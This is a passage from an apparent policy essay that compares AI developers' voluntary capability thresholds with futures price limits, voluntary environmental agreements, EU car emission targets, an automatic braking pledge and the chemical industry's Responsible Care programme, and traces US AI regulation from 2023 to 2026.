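Being able to trade elsewhere when futures hit a price limit can also do some good. Chicago's livestock options start trading later than the futures and expire earlier, so on some limit days traders had no options to use. Reiffen and Buyuksahin compared the mornings after limit days with and without options trading. In pork bellies, the gap between buyers' and sellers' quoted prices averaged 82 cents when options had been unavailable the day before and 55 cents when they had been available. On similar days without a limit hit, the figures were 57 and 44 cents, so options helped more after a limit. Only 26 of the limit days lacked options, but the result makes sense because traders who have already learned roughly what a good is worth need less protection against dealing with someone better informed.

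### The magnet effect

A limit may change behaviour before the price reaches it. A fund that plans to sell 1,000 cotton contracts over a day would normally spread out the sales to avoid pushing the price down. If the price has already fallen 1.5 cents and the limit is two cents, the fund may fear that it will be unable to sell the rest, and so sell everything at once. This pushes the price closer to the limit, which gives other sellers more reason to hurry. Traders call this the magnet effect. In Subrahmanyam's (1994) formal model of the effect, the prospect of a halt leads traders to bring their trades forward, which can increase both trading and price swings.

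Traders may also do the opposite and hold back when a halt is likely, as in a later model by Subrahmanyam (1997). Or they may expect a limit to steady the price and trade accordingly. *Limits to linear price behavior* (Hall and Kofman, 2001) applied a model of currencies that governments keep within a band. In that model, the price responds less to news as it nears the edge of the band. Hall and Kofman found some evidence of this in five Chicago farm contracts during quiet periods, but none in volatile periods, when limits matter most.

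Tests of the magnet effect have given mixed results. Share trading in Taiwan and Istanbul accelerated as prices approached their limits. For wheat, *Ex-ante and Ex-post Effects of Price Limits in Commodity Futures Markets* (Fontinelle and Janzen, 2020) compares three American contracts that had limits with a Paris contract that had none, using data from 2007 to 2019. It uses a Chicago rule that since 2014 has reset the wheat limit every six months to about 7% of recent prices, with a minimum of 30 cents a bushel. Moves of at least 25 cents were slightly rarer when the limit was tighter, which suggests that traders held back. But once such a move had begun, the price was more likely to hit a tighter limit, which Fontinelle and Janzen interpret as a magnet effect.

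The second result is weak evidence of haste. A price that has moved 25 cents has to move another five to reach a 30-cent limit and another 35 to reach a 60-cent limit. Prices would therefore hit the tighter limit more often even if every trader ignored the limits. Fontinelle and Janzen also found that trading surged just before a hit, but important news also makes trading surge. To show that the limit caused the surge, a researcher would need to know how traders would have responded to the same news without a limit.

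### Shanghai in 2016 and London in 2022

The best-known case of a possible magnet effect comes from China, where the stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016. A circuit breaker halts the whole market instead of restricting the price of a single contract. China's securities regulator had approved the rule, which was mandatory for traders. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5% from the previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

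The rule took effect on Monday 4 January, and the index fell through both thresholds that afternoon. It did so again on Thursday 7 January, when the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. That evening the regulator announced that it would suspend the rule from the next day. It said that some investors had traded early as the index neared the thresholds, and that this had made the index fall faster.

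The design encouraged investors to sell quickly, because they knew after the first halt that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. The American equivalent, as Fontinelle and Janzen describe it, halts trading for 15 minutes at 7% and again at 13%, and closes the market at 20%, so prices can fall much further between the first halt and the close. Investors in China also had other reasons to sell that week, as the country's currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Shares fell further later in January, after the regulator had removed the circuit breaker.

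The London Metal Exchange, by contrast, had no daily price limit when it needed one. On 8 March 2022 the price of nickel more than doubled within hours to over $100,000 a tonne, as traders who had bet on a fall tried to buy nickel to close their positions. The exchange could not see much of the largest bet, because it was held in private contracts with banks. The exchange suspended nickel trading and cancelled that day's trades. It then introduced a daily limit of 15% for its other main metals from 15 March, and reopened nickel on 16 March with a limit of 5%.

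The nickel price immediately fell to the limit. The exchange widened it to 8%, then 12%, then 15%, and the price fell by the maximum each day. Starting from about $48,000, the last closing price before the suspension, four such falls give:

48,000 × 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.88 × 0.85 ≈ 31,400

The limits spread a fall of about a third over four trading days. This gave traders time to find money for their deposits, but it also prevented willing sellers from selling their nickel. The exchange had set the limit itself and relaxed it three times in less than a week. Relaxing it was probably sensible, since a limit of 5% would have kept the market closed to most sellers for longer.

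A trading pause seems to help most when it attracts people willing to trade against the price move. Recent evidence from the Tokyo stock market suggests that pauses in individual shares made prices steadier afterwards and narrowed the gap between buyers' and sellers' quotes, because such traders placed orders during the pause. Rarely traded shares benefited most. The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling.

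### How far the comparison with AI holds

Applying these results to AI developers' thresholds is an argument by analogy, because none of the economists was writing about AI. Some parts of the analogy are much stronger than others.

Of the effects of price limits, displacement, in which traders move to a substitute, applies most closely to AI. A customer whom one developer refuses can switch in minutes if a rival's model has the same capability, but may have no alternative for some time if the developer is well ahead of its rivals. In either case, a threshold should cover the nearest substitutes for whatever it restricts. In-house use of an unreleased model is one such substitute for releasing it, just as options were a substitute for cotton futures.

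The cotton traders whose firms banned options obeyed the limit because they were already cautious, while others went elsewhere. Similarly, a hospital may accept one model's refusal, but someone who wants to build a weapon has a strong reason to try another model. Displacement could therefore be greatest among the people the threshold is meant to stop. Most of the trading that livestock limits blocked did not move to options the same day. A similar result would be good for many kinds of AI misuse, but it would help little if the harm came from one determined group that succeeded on its second attempt.

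The magnet effect is a less certain guide to how AI developers will behave. Traders hurry because the price is public and the exchange will stop the market. A developer applying its own capability threshold has less need to hurry because it controls the tests. It can postpone a test or interpret a doubtful result in its own favour. If the threshold is based on compute, it can stop just below it. Developers are more likely to rush if one threshold would stop the whole industry at once, because each would want to finish its next model before the halt, much as investors wanted to sell before Shanghai closed. A voluntary threshold that binds one company creates no such race, although the company may still rush a release before a new law takes effect.

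Price limits mostly delay a change that is coming anyway, and an AI threshold may do the same. A delay can still be worthwhile if people use the time. Nickel traders could raise money, and in Tokyo new buyers and sellers arrived. An AI developer can improve its safeguards or warn others about weaknesses that its model can exploit. A futures market reopens the next morning whether or not anything has improved, but under an if-then commitment the developer should wait until the protections are ready. An AI threshold could therefore be more useful than a price limit, provided that the developer keeps to that condition when waiting becomes expensive.

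Mistakes are harder to undo in AI than in markets. China introduced a bad rule on a Monday and dropped it that Thursday, and the London exchange cancelled a morning's trades. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Contracts also hit their price limits often enough for researchers to study thousands of cases, while AI developers have few threshold crossings to learn from, and a single failure might be catastrophic. These differences are an argument for setting AI thresholds more cautiously than price limits, and for relaxing them only after evidence has accumulated.

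The comparison with AI thresholds is weakest on who bears the harm. Most people affected by a price limit chose to trade, and those who moved to options usually wanted only to protect themselves against a change in price. Their move also helped the traders who remained, as the narrower quotes in pork bellies show. If an AI threshold leads a would-be attacker to switch to another developer, the potential victims gain nothing from the switch.

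## Voluntary limits adopted under the threat of regulation

In 1925 the Chicago Board of Trade accepted limits on wheat prices that it disliked rather than risk something worse. Economists have studied this choice mostly in pollution control, where companies often promise cuts while a legislature is considering a law. Their models show how strict a limit a threatened company will accept and how far it will want to loosen that limit if the threat fades. Since 2023 the threat of federal regulation in the United States has fallen and then risen again, so the models also suggest how AI developers' thresholds should have changed.

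### How much restraint a threat can buy

In the model of Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, an official offers a polluting company a deal. If the company cuts its pollution to an agreed level, the official will not seek a law. If it refuses, the legislature may pass a law that requires a stricter level. The company compares the certain cost of the deal with the average cost of refusing, and accepts a voluntary level v if

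C(v) ≤ p × C(L)

Here p is the probability of a law, L is the level the law would require, and C is the cost to the company of reaching a given level.

Suppose the cost is the square of the level and the law would require a level of 10, which would cost the company 100. If the law has an even chance of passing, refusing a voluntary limit costs the company 50 on average. It therefore accepts any level up to about 7.1, the square root of 50.

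| Chance of a law | Average cost of refusing | Strictest level the company accepts | Average level if everyone waits for the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 7.1 | 5 |
| 90% | 90 | 9.5 | 9 |

The deal can beat waiting because each step costs more than the one before. Going from 0 to 5 costs the company 25, and going from 5 to 10 costs another 75, so it would rather accept 7 than face an even chance of 0 or 10. If each step cost the same, the strictest level it would accept at a 50% threat would be 5, and the deal would have no advantage over waiting. Rising costs are plausible for an AI developer, since testing a model is fairly cheap, monitoring everyone who uses it is expensive, and withholding it could cost a large part of a year's revenue.

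The deal is weaker than the law because the company gives up its chance of escaping regulation altogether by agreeing to it. In this example, the company would accept 10 only if the law were certain to pass. The gap narrows if complying with the law would cost more than reaching the same level voluntarily. If rigid rules raised the cost of reaching level 10 from 100 to 125, an 80% chance of the law passing would be enough to make the company accept 10 voluntarily. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), which presents an earlier version of the model, similarly concludes that a likely enough law can produce the level that is best for society, though this is not guaranteed.

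The level of 7.1 is also only the most that the company would concede, and the official has a minimum. Suppose the public gains 20 from each unit of restraint, so that the benefit of level q after the company's costs is 20q − q². This peaks at 100 when q is 10. A 50% chance of a law requiring that level is then worth 50, the same as a guaranteed level of about 2.9, which is the lowest the official would accept. Any deal between 2.9 and 7.1 leaves both sides better off than waiting, but an official who negotiates poorly could get less restraint than the average of 5 that waiting would bring.

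In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) show that in models of this kind there is always a deal that the company and the official both prefer to legislation. Both value certainty, and the official avoids the work of getting a bill passed. But Fleckinger and Glachant assume that the company complies once it has agreed, and they acknowledge that deals are possible in fewer cases if enforcement is imperfect.

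The company in this model also decides only once. That suits a factory that installs a filter, since the filter will still be there after the threat of regulation fades. An AI developer has to keep paying for its threshold with every new AI system. A developer that agreed to level 7 under a 50% threat bears a cost of 49. If the threat drops to 10%, having no agreement would cost it only 10 on average, and it would want to retreat to about 3.2. Because the level varies with the square root of the threat, a threat one-fifth as large still supports nearly half the restraint.

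### Restraint before anyone asks

A company can limit itself before an official offers a deal. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that if companies reduce a harm enough, the people who would have campaigned for a law may decide that the remaining improvement is not worth the time and money a campaign takes. They also found that companies released less toxic waste when the threat of regulation grew. They measured the threat by membership of conservation groups. This measure is reasonable but imperfect, because members may also put pressure on companies as customers or employees.

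A stronger threat of regulation doesn't always produce more voluntary restraint. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) models a campaign group that watches what an industry does and then decides whether to push for a law. The group and the industry have no binding agreement, so the group can accept the industry's restraint and campaign anyway.

To adapt their model to the earlier example, suppose the group gains 1 from each unit of restraint, loses 1 by campaigning, and a law would again require level 10. If the industry has already restrained itself to level V, a campaign gains the group p × (10 − V) on average. The group won't campaign if this gain is no more than 1, so the industry has to reach at least level 10 − 1/p to prevent a campaign.

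| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Level needed to keep the group at home | Most the industry would accept | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 3.2 | Nothing, because nobody will campaign |
| 15% | 3.3 | 3.9 | Restrains itself to 3.3 |
| 50% | 8 | 7.1 | Nothing, and takes its chances with the law |
| 90% | 8.9 | 9.5 | Restrains itself to 8.9 |

In the third row, the group would want too much in return for not pushing for the bill, so the industry gives up trying to satisfy it. An official who could promise to drop the bill could have obtained up to 7.1 from the same industry under the same threat. This favours a negotiated pledge over a framework that a company publishes on its own, provided the official can keep the promise.

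An industry may not know how easily its opponents can mount a campaign. Lyon and Maxwell find that this uncertainty sometimes leads companies to restrain themselves more, so that they satisfy even a group that could campaign easily. They offer this to explain why some American companies cut greenhouse gases in the early 2000s, when the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. Companies can therefore feel threatened even when there is no bill.

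### When one threat hangs over a whole industry

A law usually applies to every company in an industry, including those that had already restrained themselves. If enough companies restrain themselves to prevent the law, one that does nothing escapes it too. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this free-rider problem with two identical polluters. Each earns $100 if it emits 10 units, and a company that cuts its emissions by x units loses x² dollars. The government wants to reduce total emissions from 20 units to 16, and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the companies don't make the cut themselves. Under the tax, each company would cut its emissions to 8 units and be left with $64.

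| | Second company joins | Second company stays out |
|---|---|---|
| First company joins | Each earns $96 | First earns $84, second earns $100 |
| First company stays out | First earns $100, second earns $84 | Each earns $64 |

If one company joins, the other earns more by staying out ($100) than by joining ($96). If one stays out, the other earns more by joining and making the whole cut itself ($84) than by also staying out ($64). One company therefore makes the cut alone. The industry meets the target and avoids the tax, but the cut costs more than it would if the two companies had shared it.

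Even this outcome is less secure under a stricter target. If the government wants total emissions of 12, a company that makes the whole cut alone earns $36, the same as it would under the tax. It then has no reason to make the other company's share of the cut, and the voluntary scheme may collapse.

The arithmetic is less encouraging for AI. A careful polluter can make up for a careless one by cutting more, but an AI developer that monitors its own users twice as closely does nothing about a dangerous model that a rival has released. If that model causes a disaster, lawmakers will probably regulate the careful developer as well. Careful companies may then prefer a law that binds everyone. Lyon and Maxwell acknowledge that businesses do not always want to prevent regulation, since it may raise their rivals' costs. In that case the background threat of regulation is less effective, because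 a company that wants a law won't restrain itself to avoid one.

### Whether a deal weakens the case for a law

Critics of voluntary agreements object that companies offer modest restraint to make a stricter law look unnecessary. Fleckinger and Glachant's model supports a version of this objection. In the model, an official can make a law more likely by working for it, but has less reason to do so if the company has already solved part of the problem.

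In the earlier example, suppose that raising the chance of a law to p takes the official 100p² in effort. If the company has done nothing, a law would be worth 100 to the public, and the official does best to work until the chance reaches 50%. If the company instead restrains itself to level 2 before negotiations begin, at a cost of 4, the public already has a net benefit of 36. A law would then add only 64, so the official stops at 32%. Refusing a deal now costs the company about 35 on average instead of 50, so the strictest level it will accept falls from 7.1 to 5.9.

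The same early restraint is good for the public if the official can seek a law but cannot make a deal, because the public keeps level 2 even if the bill fails. The expected benefit, net of the official's effort, rises from 25 to about 46. So Fleckinger and Glachant object to early self-regulation only when a voluntary agreement follows it. AI policy in the United States has followed that sequence, since most of the large developers had published frameworks before they signed an accord with the White House in 2026.

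Defenders of voluntary agreements reply that critics compare them with a law that no legislature would pass. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models an environmental lobby and an industry lobby whose competition to influence the legislature determines how likely a law is. A voluntary agreement that improves on the expected result of that contest still emerges, and it is more efficient than the quota the legislature would have imposed. Lobbying against a law therefore does not by itself make a voluntary agreement harmful.

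The reply is sound only if there is a real prospect of legislation. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments may instead use voluntary programmes as weak tools when political opposition rules out anything stronger. Such a programme does the public little harm, because no law was coming anyway, but it also achieves little. Whether an AI pledge does any good therefore depends heavily on what would have happened if the companies had refused to sign.

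### The threat in the United States from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 the Biden White House secured a pledge from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release and protect unreleased weights. The pledge had no penalties, and the companies intended it to last until regulations covered the same ground. The government went further in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests.

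President Trump revoked this executive order in January 2025, which he could do without Congress. Another of his orders that month directed officials to develop a strategy for American dominance in AI, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan And Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). The plan followed in July. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* predicted that the administration would use its available tools to keep government from slowing AI down, but warned that it might be unable to free developers from the growing body of state rules or from regulation abroad. The threat of federal regulation had dropped sharply, but developers still faced the threat of regulation from California and Europe.

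Washington became more interested in oversight in 2026, though still on a voluntary basis. In June, Trump ordered a scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release, apparently because of their cybersecurity risks, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) recounts. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump characterised as "self-policing". Each company promised to

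- monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, during training and after release;
- give an internal team the job of checking that the monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too;
- put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole system.

These promises address who judges a model, a weak point of most company frameworks, but they barely address the other parts of a threshold. The Accord sets no value at which a company must delay a model and no penalty for breaking a promise. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, it also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so each company can choose its own. Of the twelve developers that had published frameworks by the end of 2025, six did not sign, including Microsoft and Amazon.

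In the economists' models, the official gives up a law in exchange for the company's restraint. The Accord contains no such exchange. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump could veto a federal bill, but he cannot promise that Congress won't pass one or that the states won't pass their own. In this respect the Accord is more like a framework that companies publish in the hope of discouraging their critics than a negotiated deal.

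Five weeks later, voters gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The poll question combined AI and data centres, so the result probably overstates how many voters had dangerous models in mind, since someone worried about electricity bills would have given the same answer.

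A federal law is more likely than it was, but the president could still veto it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans support regulation. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety, and several pending bills have sponsors from both. State governments may act sooner, since Democrats took full control of six more of them.

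The Accord became more specific after the election. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced dates for some of the promises. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will introduce controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review their compliance. A federal task force that Trump announced in October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, which is more than they could check under the September text, but the new deadlines still do not require any company to hold back a model.

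### Whether company thresholds followed the threat

Some of the timing fits Segerson and Miceli's model. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, between the White House pledge and the executive order, when federal regulation seemed to be approaching. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, published after Trump had revoked the order, lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The signatories of the Accord accepted dates for their auditors a month after an election in which the issue of AI had counted against the government's light approach to regulation.

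Other events do not fit well with the theory that the threat of regulation leads companies to adopt voluntary limits. Several developers added precautionary safeguards in 2025, when the threat of federal regulation was at its weakest, and more companies published frameworks that year. Defenders of the theory could answer that state and European law kept the total threat high, or that companies were preparing for a less friendly Congress. Both answers are plausible, but if the theory can explain restraint under a low threat as easily as under a high one, timing alone is not enough evidence for it.

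The events that fit this pattern also have other explanations. OpenAI's escape clause refers to rivals, and competition would have given the company a reason to want it whoever was president. Models became much more capable between 2023 and 2026, which is a reason to tighten safeguards under any government. Crowell & Moring expect the new Congress to concentrate on cybersecurity partly because AI agents had recently broken into computer systems. Those breaches made regulation more likely, but they also alarmed developers, who had to explain them to customers and might have tightened their controls without pressure from Washington.

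It is also unclear whether every company wants to avoid a law, since Anthropic's chief executive has asked for mandatory thresholds. If he meant it, Anthropic's restraint in the autumn of 2026 was not an attempt to forestall regulation. But he may have expected the call to fail, in which case he risked little by making it. The model cannot distinguish these cases because it assumes that companies see a law as a burden.

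The threat of federal regulation has changed greatly only twice since 2023, falling in January 2025 and rising in the autumn of 2026. If company thresholds had moved at random, they would have had a one-in-four chance of matching both changes. Studying more companies doesn't help much, because all the large American developers faced the same changes at the same time. Maxwell and colleagues could compare releases of toxic chemicals under stronger and weaker threats. A similar study of AI would need developers that face different threats but are otherwise similar, and Chinese, European and American developers differ in far more than their governments. Even the new state governments may not provide this comparison, because a state can regulate any developer that sells its models there, wherever it is based.

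## Industries that tried voluntary and mandated limits

Some older industries allow comparisons that AI does not. European carmakers faced first a voluntary limit on carbon dioxide emissions and then a legal one, and the laboratory test stayed the same for most of that time. In the American chemical industry, some companies joined a voluntary safety programme while similar companies did not. Each case gives some idea of what companies would have done without the limit, although neither was a controlled experiment.

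### Carbon dioxide from new European cars

The average new car in the EU emitted 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in 1995. In 1998 ACEA, the association of European carmakers, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would average 140 grams by 2008, a cut of 25%. DieselNet's *EU* also lists an interim range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003 and a possible extension to 120 grams by 2012. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises with a deadline of 2009. The European Commission (1998) approved of the target partly because it was clearly quantified. The World Resources Institute's *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement* explains that observers expected the Commission to regulate if the industry missed the target.

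At first the carmakers were on schedule. According to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005), the average new car emitted almost 12% less in 2003 than in 1995. This brought the average to about 164 grams, slightly better than the interim range. Progress then slowed, and new cars still averaged 153.5 grams in 2008, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010). The industry had made 32.5 grams of the promised 46-gram cut, or about 71%. The 2008 figure omits a correction of about one gram for a change in the test. It also includes the Asian carmakers, whose deadline was a year later, though they were unlikely to make up a shortfall of 13.5 grams in that time.

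One weakness of the agreement was that it set a target for each association but not for individual companies. The World Resources Institute expected costs to differ between carmakers and noted that the public could not see how. A company that sold large cars could leave the cuts to companies that sold small ones. Dawson and Segerson describe this free-rider problem, and in this case the threat of a law was not enough to overcome it.

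The EU replaced the agreement in 2009 with a regulation that set a target average of 130 grams by 2015. Each manufacturer had its own limit, which was higher for makers of heavier cars. A company over its limit owed a fine on every car it sold: €5 for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A company that sold a million cars and exceeded its limit by 10 grams would owe €710 million.

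The industry's average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early, and was about 120 grams in 2015. It fell by 2.5 grams a year between 1995 and 2008 and by about 4.8 grams a year between 2008 and 2015. At the earlier pace, it would have reached only 136 grams by 2015. Some of the improvement probably had other causes, such as the recession, which encouraged people to buy smaller cars. Taxes also contributed, but tax incentives and better information for buyers had been part of the EU's strategy since 1995 (Council of the EU, 2008), so they don't easily explain why progress sped up.

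All these figures come from a laboratory test, and carmakers learned to do well on it. They could fit tyres that rolled easily, fully charge the battery beforehand and test a light version of the car. Comparisons with drivers' fuel records suggest that new cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. The official average fell 29% over those years, from about 170 grams to 120. With the gap added to each figure, emissions on the road fell only 8%, from about 185 grams to 170.

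The gap between test and road results had already begun to grow under the voluntary agreement, which used the same test, so the law did not create it. But fines gave carmakers a stronger reason to lower their test results by any legal means. The law clearly did better than the agreement on the official test, but its advantage on the road was much smaller. A penalty makes a company care about what the regulator measures, which helps the public only to the extent that the measurement tracks the harm. The EU began to introduce a more realistic test in 2017.

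### Automatic emergency braking in the United States

An automatic emergency brake detects an imminent collision and slows or stops the car if the driver does not react. In March 2016, 20 carmakers promised to make these brakes standard on virtually all new cars by the reporting year that began on 1 September 2022. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, arranged the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. The 20 carmakers together held more than 99% of the American market, according to NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers* (2016).

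The pledge set a fairly low standard for automatic braking. According to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*, each manufacturer had to attest that its system would earn at least the middle rating, "advanced", in the institute's track tests. A system could qualify without preventing the crash if it slowed the car by 10 miles an hour in a test at 25 miles an hour.

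The carmakers kept the promise, though some were slow to do so. NHTSA announced in its first progress report that four of the 20 had made the brakes standard on more than half of their 2017 models. A year later, ten had equipped more than half of their vehicles, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. By August 2022, 15 had put them on more than 95% of their light vehicles. These included Stellantis, the maker of Jeeps and Chryslers, which had equipped only 43% the year before, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). Cars.com reported in *IIHS, Consumer Reports* that the last five, including General Motors and Kia, met the commitment in 2023.

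It is harder to say how many of these brakes exist because of the pledge, since almost every carmaker signed and there is no group of non-members for comparison. Tesla, Volvo and Mercedes-Benz had equipped at least 93% of their vehicles by August 2018, four years early, and would probably have done so without the pledge. IIHS's safety ratings, which carmakers use in advertising, also rewarded the brakes. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* estimated that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. IIHS had found that the brakes halve rear-end crashes, but the pledge deserves credit only for brakes that carmakers would otherwise have left out or added later.

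The pledge gave carmakers until 2025–26 to equip heavier vehicles, those weighing between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds when fully loaded. When General Motors had equipped nearly all its lighter vehicles, it had equipped just 6% of its heavier ones. Stellantis had equipped 47% of its heavier vehicles and Ford 78%, while Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had finished. General Motors' record suggests that it was working to the deadlines, though buyers of heavy pickup trucks may also have cared less about automatic braking.

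NHTSA issued a mandatory standard in April 2024, eight years after the pledge. It requires new light vehicles to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The carmakers' trade association asked a federal court to overturn it in January 2025. The standard as issued gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply, so in 2026 there are no results to compare with the pledge's.

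The voluntary pledge spread a modest version of the technology quickly, and NHTSA argued in 2016 that writing a rule would take three years longer. But carmakers did not voluntarily offer the much better performance that the 2024 standard requires, and they fought the requirement in court.

### Responsible Care and the problem of who joins

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By 1990 only 14% of the American public had a favourable opinion of it, down from 30% ten years earlier. The industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that the programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but that each company chose its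 own pollution targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

A voluntary scheme like this may attract poor performers. Suppose eight members each release 10 tonnes of toxic waste per hundred workers and two members each release 30. Outsiders who know only which companies belong will judge each of them by the average, 14 tonnes. The two dirty companies will look less than half as bad as they are, and the clean ones will look worse than they are. When poor performers join to benefit from the group's reputation, the problem is called adverse selection. Clean companies may then leave to protect their own reputations, which worsens the average and gives the remaining clean companies more reason to leave. Even a company that joins in good faith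 may make less effort once membership has reduced the pressure on it, a problem economists call moral hazard.

King and Lenox tested for both problems with data on 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's releases with their estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally release.

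In 1990, companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. The programme may have inherited these companies rather than attracted them through adverse selection, since most had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed and so cannot have joined to use the programme as protection from scrutiny. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

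The evidence on effort is more damaging, because members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members of similar size and type. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped by directing public attention towards companies outside it.

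A comparison like this can mislead if companies join Responsible Care for reasons related to their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, therefore looked for influences on membership that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey may make the company more likely to join. That pressure should not directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to be an effect of membership. The method fails if Dow also uses what it learns in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, but this would make Responsible Care look better than it was.

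Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, did not reduce air pollution per worker. The likely effect ranged from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. A later version of the analysis, with 3,278 plants, found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, about as much as the industry normally cuts in four years. The estimates differ on whether the programme did harm, but both make a substantial benefit unlikely.

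Responsible Care may have been better at preventing accidents than at reducing pollution. For the same years, one estimation method gives 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 members' plants, a fall of 69%. Another gives only 0.66 fewer, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. A difference between accidents and pollution would make sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms people who live nearby. Exchanges likewise kept price limits longest where their own members stood to lose money.

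In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King reports that the industry responded to its critics by introducing outside verification and a system for disciplining members, and that members became more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. His own research helped bring about these reforms, so he may be inclined to see them favourably.

From 2005, members had to be certified by an independent outsider. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares accidents at members' and non-members' plants before and after 2005, using 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010, and finds no significant effect. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Certification may also have come too late to add much if members had already made the easier safety improvements. Certifiers mainly check that a company has the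 right procedures, which don't guarantee that it releases less waste. Certification also relies on the certifiers' honesty, and experiments on auditors suggest that this depends on who pays them.

### How much voluntary programmes usually achieve

The chemical industry might have been unusually bad at regulating itself. In 2007 Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, published a book of case studies of seven voluntary environmental programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Where possible, the studies estimated what would have happened without the programme. *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, published in *Resources*, reports effects ranging from nothing to a 28% reduction. Every programme concerned with energy or greenhouse gases achieved a reduction of less than 10%, typically about 5%.

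The largest effect came from 33/50, an American programme that asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Releases fell by more than the targets, but other rules, including an international treaty to protect the ozone layer, already required some of the cuts. One study left out two chemicals that the treaty covered and found that companies in the programme had increased their emissions. The estimate for 33/50 is therefore much less secure than the figure of about 5% for energy.

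Companies can keep a voluntary promise without changing their behaviour, as Germany's cement industry did. In 1995, German industry promised to cut its fuel consumption by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005, and it had fulfilled most of its commitments by 2000. But cement makers improved their fuel efficiency no faster under the promise than they had on average over the previous two decades. Climate Wise, an American programme, let companies choose their own actions to reduce greenhouse gases. It had little or no effect on their fuel use and slightly increased their electricity use, though the increase disappeared within two years.

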